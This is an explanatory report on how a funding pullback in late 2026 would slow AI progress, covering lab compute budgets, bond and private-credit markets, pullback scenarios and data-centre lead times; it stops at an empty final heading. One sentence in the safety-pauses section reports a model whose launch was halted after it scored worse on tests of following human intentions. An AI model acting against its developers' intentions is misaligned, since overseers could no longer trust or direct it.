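# How a funding pullback would affect the pace of AI progress

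## What AI progress is made of and what the money buys

ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems run on large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Computers set the weights by processing enormous quantities of text, code and images. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies make nearly all of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have improved their models largely by using more computing power every year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI.

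Investors and lenders have supplied much of the money for AI chips, data centres and training runs. A funding pullback is a fall in how much they are willing to provide. This money has been harder to raise since October 2026. How much a pullback would slow AI progress depends first on what the money was paying for.

### The stages of making a model

Engineers count a computer's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and use the word compute for the total.

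A company spends compute on a new model long before it trains the version it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) write that this earlier work includes running experiments at various scales, testing which ideas work, generating synthetic data (text that an existing model writes for a new one to learn from), and training whole models that the company never releases.

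The next step is the main training run, called pre-training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real fragment more likely. Repeating this over trillions of fragments can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but is poor at following instructions.

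Post-training makes the pretrained model usable. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Outsiders know little about how much compute this takes. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training for o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, used between 1% and 30% as much compute as it took to train the models they presumably started from.

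When the company releases a model, it copies the finished weights to its servers, and every answer to a user then uses compute. The cost of serving the model therefore grows with its use, unlike the one-off expense of a training run.

Three terms separate these uses:

- Training compute produces a released model. The run behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate.
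- Experimental compute tries out research ideas, for example by training ten small models on different mixtures of data to see which learns fastest.
- Inference compute runs a finished model, as when a chatbot replies to a question.

These categories overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, the model generates huge numbers of answers, so much of training consists of inference. Researchers also use finished models to write their code, which makes some inference compute a research expense. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

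### How labs divide their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final pre-training and post-training runs for models that OpenAI released. The remaining $4.5 billion or so, roughly two thirds of its total compute spending that year, went to experiments, broadly defined to include synthetic data, unreleased models and trials of new methods.

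The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the last quarter is a projection. The totals presumably exclude Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

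For the final runs, Epoch AI had to work from the hardware. It supposed that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, occupied 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values inside those ranges, say 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give 173 million chip-hours and a cost of about $350 million. For models with a known or estimated FLOP count, the conversion is:

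cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 GPU peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. If GPT-4o's final training run took 10^25 FLOP on H100s that ran at 30% of peak and cost $2 an hour each, the run cost a little under $20 million.

None of these guesses changes the main finding. If every input for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, still under a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. Changing the research write-off period from two years to one or three moves the final runs' share only to about 12% or 8%, respectively. A more serious limitation is that the figures measure dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after failed jobs, so their share of the computation performed is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

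Denain and Wu checked the pattern against two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. One might expect a company behind the frontier to experiment less, since it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's figure fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and figures from three companies, with wide error margins, are not enough to confirm or reject it.

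Newer figures show how labs divide compute between customers and research, but not how much of the research compute goes to experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, a smaller research share than in 2024. Anthropic's research share rose. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, used the company's October 2026 prospectus to calculate that at most 27% of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 served paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. By subtracting the cost of serving customers and a maximum for free access, the outlet estimated that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

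The size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to how much a lab spends on progress. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably used more in total, including experiments.

### Algorithms, effective compute and time horizon

Experiments produce algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same result with less compute. If a new training method needs 10^25 FLOP to match a score that previously took 3 × 10^25, algorithms have become three times as efficient.

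Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a lab trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, using algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. Last year's algorithms would have needed 12 times last year's compute to do as well. That is about 3.6 doublings, 2 from compute and 1.6 from algorithms. Fourfold growth is realistic for a lab's total compute, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The threefold gain from algorithms is only an illustration.

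Time horizon measures what a model can do, unlike effective compute, which measures what goes into it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

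### Why a cut falls on research too

Suppose the lab's money stops growing and its compute stays flat. This removes the 4 from the calculation above, but effective compute still triples if the algorithmic gain stays at 3. That gain could shrink, however, because better methods come partly from experiments, which also need compute, as Epoch AI notes in explaining why it tracks computing power. If a shortage of experiments cut the algorithmic gain to 2, effective compute would only double. How strongly algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute is one of the main disagreements in the subject.

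Much of the loss would plausibly fall on experiments. A lab short of money has a strong motive to keep serving its customers, because they bring in revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving them. A lab also has a motive to protect the final training run, which produces the next model it will sell. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could have halved its spending on research and development compute and still had five times what its final runs cost. The proportions may well have changed since, and a lab might choose to delay a large run to keep its researchers supplied with compute. Either way, the cut would affect more than the few giant runs that attract attention.

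The money also has to be turned into chips and data centres before anyone can use it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic's expansion, lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, while separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centres. Not all capital expenditure, or capex (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips), buys compute that researchers can use the same year. In April 2026 the largest cloud companies expected capex of nearly $700 billion for the year, but some of it was going on upkeep and on data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

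### Share prices, investment and progress

An "AI crash" can mean falling share prices, falling investment, or slower progress in the technology. These can happen together or separately.

A share price is what buyers will pay for a piece of a company, so a drop in the price does not itself shut down any chips. Similarly, a rise in a company's value can produce a large accounting loss without any spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes had become more valuable mainly because Anthropic had.

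A company's valuation affects how easily it can raise money. A company worth $2 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling 5% of itself. At half that valuation, it must sell 10% to raise the same amount, and its owners may decide to raise less.

Investment is the money that companies spend on chips, buildings and power. Much of it is under contract, so it can hold up for some time after prices fall. In November 2026, after weeks of investor worry about high valuations and heavy spending, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). However, a company that cannot raise the money may have to renegotiate its commitments.

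Technical progress, meaning improvement in what the best models can do, is less closely tied to investment than it appears, because capex adds to a stock of chips that keep working. By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If buyers added 10 million a year and retired none, the stock would still grow by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects no "wall" if compute growth at the leading labs slows, since companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute. That argument assumes capex stays flat, which would be a mild pullback. It also concerns the total stock of chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a lab that ran out of money could lose access to chips that kept running for other customers.

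Revenue is no better a measure of progress. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. But it also argues that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing AI.

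### Three questions about a pullback

The effect of a funding pullback on AI capability depends on three questions, the first of which is how much compute would be lost. Three scenarios cover the range. In a Tightening, compute for research and training grows at half its former rate, for instance doubling each year instead of quadrupling. In a Freeze, spending on this compute stays flat, so the amount grows only as chips get cheaper per unit of work, historically by about 30% a year according to Epoch AI. In a Crash, outside finance stops, and compute for research and training stops growing or falls for several years.

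Some of the slowdown that people might blame on a pullback would have come anyway, because fourfold annual growth in compute was unlikely to continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, which would give them about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

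Without the lost compute, researchers could still find better algorithms, refine existing models through further post-training, let models reason for longer when answering users, and give them ways to store and reuse information. All of these need some compute, but much less than a new frontier training run.

The last question is how long the effect would persist. In a slowdown, the best models improve less quickly than before, while in a plateau they improve little or not at all. A plateau would take much more to produce, because compute would have to stop growing and developers would have to exhaust the cheaper ways to improve models before funding returned.

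## How frontier AI is financed and how the money could stop

The amount of compute a pullback would remove depends on which funders withdraw. Frontier AI is funded by the profits of large technology companies, investors who buy shares, and several kinds of lender. Each group has its own reasons to stop paying, and in the last months of 2026 some did while others continued.

### Where the money comes from

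The largest source of funding for frontier AI is the cash that hyperscalers earn from their other businesses, such as software, advertising or groceries. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet. They once paid for nearly all their data centres out of earnings, but most no longer can. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

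This source would shrink if advertising or cloud sales fell. Shareholders can also force a cut by selling their shares. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after the company disclosed that its cash flow had become more negative. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

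OpenAI and Anthropic have no profitable parent, so they raise money by selling shares. When share prices fall, they must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and investors who have just lost money on Nvidia or Alphabet have less to invest in similar companies. Even rich companies now compete for this money. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and that a committee of its board argued for acting "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market".

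Bonds are loans that investors can trade. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today, and its spread is the gap between that yield and the yield on a comparable government bond, usually measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Companies with good credit ratings sell "investment-grade" bonds, and weaker companies have to offer much higher yields. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*.

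Companies usually borrow less when yields rise, but hyperscalers have kept borrowing. Strategists at the hedge fund Sona Asset Management estimated that if spreads rose by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, hyperscalers would mainly respond by borrowing for shorter periods (Vossos, *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*). Higher borrowing costs alone are therefore unlikely to stop them. A run of credit downgrades might, and so might lenders reaching the limit of what they can hold in one industry. S&P Global, a rating agency, lowered its outlook on Meta to "negative" on 30 October and expects Meta's spending to exceed its cash from operations by $71 billion in 2027. A technology lender at a large European bank told Bloomberg that his bank was already near its limit.

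Many data centres depend instead on loans to a company that owns a single site. Private-credit funds, which lend directly rather than buying traded bonds, provide much of this money alongside banks and insurers. The loans are repaid from rent, which begins only when the building opens, so lenders worry about delays, as well as whether the tenant will stay and how quickly the chips inside will lose value. Infobae, citing Bloomberg and Semafor, reports that a hedge fund refused a deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran three months late. The head of Ares Management, a large private-credit firm, said it would avoid loans for chips because he did not know how to judge their depreciation.

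Suppliers can reassure such lenders by promising to cover losses if the customer stops paying. A guarantee requires no cash up front, so a chipmaker can support more borrowing than it could afford to lend. However, the supplier may have to pay just when its own sales are collapsing, and its guarantee stops helping the borrower once investors doubt that the supplier could pay.

The most exposed companies are neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods, according to New York Times reporting cited in Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). If customers leave, it has no other business to pay the rent. By early December its unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5%, and it had said it planned to avoid more unsecured borrowing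 at such rates through 2027. But it could still borrow against chips. It expected its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, to yield 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the associated capital spending, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*.

### What happened between October and December 2026

Borrowing began to fall before share prices did. Worldwide AI-related borrowing peaked at $113 billion in June, then fell every month to reach $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 聯合新聞網's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減*. Large technology groups sold about $306 billion of investment-grade bonds in the United States from January to August, but none in September.

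Morgan Stanley called the September slowdown in AI bond sales a pause. It thought companies had borrowed early in the year, political opposition was holding up new data centres, and a sharp rise in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate, according to 高智谋's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. For strong borrowers, the slowdown did prove temporary. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October, its first sale in the United States since 2017, and Oracle sold $10 billion days later, according to newmoney's *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (2026). By 2 December, AI-related debt sales for the year had passed $500 billion.

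Borrowing by weaker companies did not recover. AI companies with low credit ratings or heavy debts raised about $14 billion in September and $5 billion in October, when all of it went to one neocloud, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, at a yield above 11%. 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026) adds that Morgan Stanley expected this market to stay subdued for the rest of the year.

A Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, carried by CNA, shows how much more lenders came to demand from each kind of borrower over the three months to early December:

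| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave (four unsecured bonds) | 557 |

Spreads are a better guide here than yields, because interest rates had risen for everyone. Yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7% by late October, but ten-year US government bond yields also rose above 5.3% in October, their highest since 2002. Khaleej Times' *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026) attributes the rise in government yields partly to inflation from the war with Iran and partly to the AI companies' own borrowing.

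Share prices peaked on 6 October. The Nasdaq then had its worst November since 2008, while the technology companies in the S&P 500 lost almost 10% in the month and Nvidia lost 25.5%, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. Nvidia's fall reflected both investors' doubts about AI spending and the resignation in mid-November of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the board reinstated eleven days later.

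OpenAI, which was raising money at the time, first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. After some investors reduced their commitments, it lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion by 30 October (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). It had secured $11 billion by early November and was still trying to raise the full $20 billion in December.

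Reports of OpenAI's revenue also conflicted. At the end of September, a source told Reuters that the company's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was approaching $70 billion (CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*). Nine days later, another report put the September figure at almost $50 billion. The difference was mostly due to accounting. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the higher figure came from an attempt to match Anthropic's method, which counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI normally leaves them out.

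The $50 billion figure is the right one for measuring OpenAI's own growth. OpenAI's chief financial officer gave a similar number in November, according to Clubic. It also fits the company's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized, because sales were rising quickly during the quarter. The higher figure may be fairer for comparisons with Anthropic.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, in the middle of the sell-off, and received orders for nearly seven times the shares available. Press reports put its proceeds at either $81 billion or more than $100 billion, depending on whether they include a private sale. The public offering first raised $81.3 billion, and the private sale, to seven technology companies, added $26 billion, for a total of $107.3 billion. The banks then used an option to buy extra shares, which raised the public part to $93.5 billion and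 the total to $119.5 billion, according to the company statement quoted in Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that.

A strong company could clearly still raise money. The $93.5 billion raised outside the private sale is better evidence of this than the $107.3 billion total, because the private buyers included Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and other companies that stand to gain when Anthropic buys more compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* reports that the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion figure discussed some months earlier.

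### Epoch AI's case that financing was not the limit

In August, before most of this, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It cited the debt behind the expansion Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders still provided nearly $50 billion, much of it before revenue rose sharply.

In the chip loan, a company set up for the purpose borrows money in stages, buys Google's chips as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the hardware. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

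The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for at most that 2.75-percentage-point difference, because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first. Google gives similar support to the data centres' lenders in case Fluidstack, the company renting the buildings for Anthropic, stops paying. Anthropic therefore needed suppliers with good credit and a believable promise to pay rent, rather than $50 billion of its own.

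This was true of Anthropic itself in the autumn. In addition to the share sale, Broadcom had begun arranging another $60 billion of chip financing for Anthropic and others. But Anthropic also depends on builders with much worse credit than its own. Nscale, a neocloud with a $45 billion Anthropic contract, had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic can leave the deal if a large West Virginia project is delayed, which protects its money but would still leave it without the compute.

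It is also unclear how much debt the guarantees can support. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. The first deal involved $34.5 billion of debt for somewhat more than one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts on similar terms would require about $600 billion. Broadcom's bonds already had the highest median spread of the five large chipmakers that Reuters examined, and investors attributed this to its Anthropic guarantees.

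Epoch AI's longer-range claim was that labs should be able to finance much larger projects if they and the market kept growing. Anthropic met that condition in the autumn, but OpenAI did not, according to the reported figures.

### Can disappointing progress cause a pullback?

A funding pullback can slow progress by reducing compute, but disappointing progress can also cause a pullback. If new models are no better than old ones, customers have less reason to spend more and investors have less reason to pay for the next model. Either way, spending and progress would fall together, and it might be hard to tell afterwards which fell first. The order matters because more money would restore the pace only if a lack of money had slowed it.

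Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects the technology to disappoint. In December 2025, Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, argued that the investment boom would collapse for four reasons:

- Customers will not pay enough to justify about $5 trillion of data centres between 2026 and 2030, especially with Chinese competitors pushing prices down.
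- AI companies will have to borrow on a huge scale against chips that may be obsolete within two or three years.
- Makers of transformers, turbines and wiring cannot expand fast enough to supply the planned buildings.
- Larger models already bring diminishing returns, because language models match patterns and lack a robust model of the world.

If the last point is right, a pullback would slow progress only a little, because the spending had already stopped producing much improvement. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) likewise described language models as "hitting a performance plateau" and presented this as a threat to the valuations.

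Sales since then do not fit that picture well. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Customers probably would not have increased their spending that fast if the products had stopped getting more useful, although sales are only an indirect measure of capability and some of the growth came from new customers. Storm's financial argument is stronger. Ma cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that data centres would have to earn a total of $8.5 trillion by the end of the decade to justify their cost, but that AI will bring in at most $3.6 trillion. Storm's worry about short-lived chips also resembles the reason Ares gave for refusing to lend.

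OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but at the end of November its run rate was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blamed the shortfall largely on a lacklustre response to GPT-6's successor, GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. After the report, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell as much as 10%, and shares in OpenAI's suppliers also fell.

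GPT-6.2 probably doesn't explain the whole stall, because OpenAI released it on 17 November and sold it for only the last two weeks of the two months in which revenue was flat. Gupta reports in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most users for it at first. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's account. The investment analyst Puru Saxena suggested that OpenAI was losing customers to competitors. Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October, so a general loss of interest in AI is unlikely that month.

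One lab's bad quarter can make money scarcer for others. OpenAI has committed to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, against sales of about $50 billion. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it was not about to run out, but it cannot meet those commitments without rapid growth or a lot of new funding. It also accounts for around half of Oracle's backlog of compute orders, by one analyst's estimate, so Oracle's lenders have to consider how well GPT-6.2 is received.

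### Moratoria and safety pauses

Some delays in late 2026 had causes other than money, and these can affect well-funded companies too. More than 1,000 US communities tried to introduce moratoria or other restrictions on AI infrastructure during the year, and developers, officials or opponents delayed, withdrew or blocked at least 47 large projects, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Parekh. Regulators in some places refused grid connections to projects that did not supply their own power.

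Safety pauses are another kind of interruption. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it follows human intentions. OpenAI still had its chips and could put them to other uses. The company had also given safety concerns as its reason for not listing its shares in 2026, a decision that put off a chance to raise money.

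Local obstacles can also become financial ones. S&P downgraded the bonds of Edged Compute, a data-centre developer, after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. A stalled project can fairly be counted as an effect of a funding pullback if it has land, permits and power but no lender. More money will not help much when a project has a lender but no permit.

### Tightening, Freeze and Crash

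The three scenarios differ in how strong a company has to be to keep raising money.

In a Tightening, which halves the growth of compute for research and training, neoclouds and developers of single sites pay very high rates for financing or get none. Hyperscalers, labs with fast-growing sales and wealthy states keep spending. The United Arab Emirates is already an important source of money. Its investors, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers of OpenAI's reduced round. SoftBank's founder was also seeking up to $100 billion from Gulf investors for AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

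In a Freeze, spending stays flat and even strong companies have to fund it mostly from what they earn. If the five big spenders had used only cash from operations in their latest quarter, they could have spent about $199 billion, 14% less than they did but nearly twice the figure from a year earlier. This is an upper limit, because it would have left nothing for dividends or share buybacks. Independent labs would have to rely on revenue and savings.

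Capex could level off without a panic. Fitch, another rating agency, expects AI capex to peak in 2027 and companies to reassess their spending in 2028 and 2029, according to a second-hand summary in *KI-Anleihen* (2026). S&P expects Meta's capex to flatten after 2028.

In a Crash, Google and Meta could still pay for some research from profits once outside finance was gone, though less if the crash also hurt advertising. Chatham House expects American AI companies would turn to defence and security work. The Pentagon had already given contracts for such work to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but with hyperscaler capex at $230 billion a quarter, these contracts would have to be enormous to fill the gap. Chatham House thinks China would be better protected because its developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private money and have favoured smaller, cheaper models.

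| Scenario | Who still pays | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Hyperscalers, fast-growing labs, Gulf state funds, lenders with chips as collateral | Weak borrowers face double-digit yields; large companies still sell bonds easily; capex plans keep rising |
| Freeze | Hyperscalers from their own cash, labs from sales and savings, some governments | Several hyperscalers hold capex flat; suppliers stop offering new guarantees; labs postpone compute contracts |
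| Crash | A few cash-rich companies at reduced levels, defence ministries, Chinese state-backed funders | Hyperscalers cancel orders; strong companies struggle to sell bonds; neoclouds or labs default and guarantors have to pay |

Debt markets in December 2026 looked like the start of a Tightening. Weak borrowers were in trouble, while hyperscalers still planned to raise their combined capex from about $800 billion in 2026 to more than $1 trillion in 2027. These signs are indirect, because the scenarios concern compute for research and training, which a lab could cut while its total compute kept growing to serve customers. Lab accounts would show such a cut more directly, and Anthropic, now a listed company, has to publish its accounts regularly.

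## How quickly a funding cut becomes a shortage of computing power

When a lender refuses to fund a new data centre, the loss of computing power begins when the site would have opened, and chips already running in older data centres are unaffected. The delay depends on what the money would have bought, since chips arrive within months but a large data centre takes years to build.

### Lead times

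Epoch AI estimated the lead time, meaning the gap between planning a project and using the result, at each scale of spending on compute:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
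| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds a little over four years, or about a year per step.

Epoch AI used this to predict a slowdown even without a pullback. Investors who are unsure whether AI will pay off prefer to spend in stages and check the return on each, and longer lead times make them wait longer between stages. OpenAI's spending on compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 in the year to mid-2025. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

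The predicted slowdown had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI also conceded that each tenfold step might add only four months, and some builders are much faster than average. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. But the lead times look about right, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware.

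In a pullback, lead times delay the shortage because projects close to completion can still open. Lead times also delay the recovery, because a lab that regains its funding may still have to wait a year or more for a new data centre.

### Orders, half-built sites and delivered chips

The easiest projects to cancel are those that are still mostly plans. Bernstein analysts estimated in October 2026 that only about 35% of the planned US data-centre pipeline was credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026). The first cancellations would therefore remove less computing power than was announced for those projects.

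The fate of half-built sites is harder to predict. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expects hyperscalers to halt construction, especially at sites they do not own. An owner who has already spent most of the budget has reason to finish, because the future rent only has to justify the remaining cost. But chips are usually the largest expense and are installed last, so a site that looks nearly complete may still need most of its spending. Some customers can also cancel if a site opens late, so delays are more dangerous when money is short.

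The effect also depends on which company fails. According to SBS's *미국 데이터센터 47건 차질*, a South Korean news report, the technology news outlet The Information argued that if a neocloud such as CoreWeave collapsed, landlords would easily find new tenants for the buildings it leases. The Information thought that trouble at companies that build their own sites, such as Nebius or Nscale, would be worse for Nvidia.

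A funding cut would least affect the chips that buyers have already received. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. If all sales had stopped then, working compute would still have grown by 25% to 67% as buyers switched on the chips they had bought. The lower figure is probably closer, since CoreWeave said its installation time fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, although chipmakers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips.

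Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its economics, argued in a discussion of a possible crash in AI shares that past investment had "baked in" much of the growth in compute. He said the effects of a cut in capital spending might not appear for a couple of years, by which time new advances might have revived investment. This persuaded a commenter who had expected lower investment and lower capability to keep driving each other down.

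The argument is stronger for chips that buyers have paid for than for contracts. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's compute agreements are conditional, so the company may spend less than their full value.

### A worked example

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute when outside finance stops, as in a Crash. Existing contracts add 80 units in the first year and 40 in the second, and nothing arrives after that. Owners retire 15% of the stock each year. At the end of the first year, 85 of the original units remain and 80 new ones have arrived, for a total of 165.

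The last column shows the stock if construction had kept growing 50% a year, adding 80, 120, 180 and then 270 units.

| Year | Stock after the cut | Stock without the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 165 | 165 |
| 2 | 180 | 260 |
| 3 | 153 | 401 |
| 4 | 130 | 611 |

The stock of computing power grows for two years after the cut and is still 30% above its starting level in year four. But compared with the path it would have followed without the cut, it is 31% lower in year two and 79% lower in year four. A lab that had planned around that path would run short of computing power while the total stock was still rising.

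The result depends on how long chips last. Accountants often assume six years, which is close to the 15% annual retirement rate used here. If owners retired 25% a year, the stock would be 155, 156, 117 and 88 over the four years, falling below its starting level in year four. In a Crash, owners would probably keep chips longer than usual, because they often remove old chips to free up power and space for better ones, and there would be few better ones to install.

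The contracted builds could also fall through. If half of the second year's 40 units never arrived, the stock would peak at 165 in year one and drop to 116 by year four.

### Why training can lose compute much sooner

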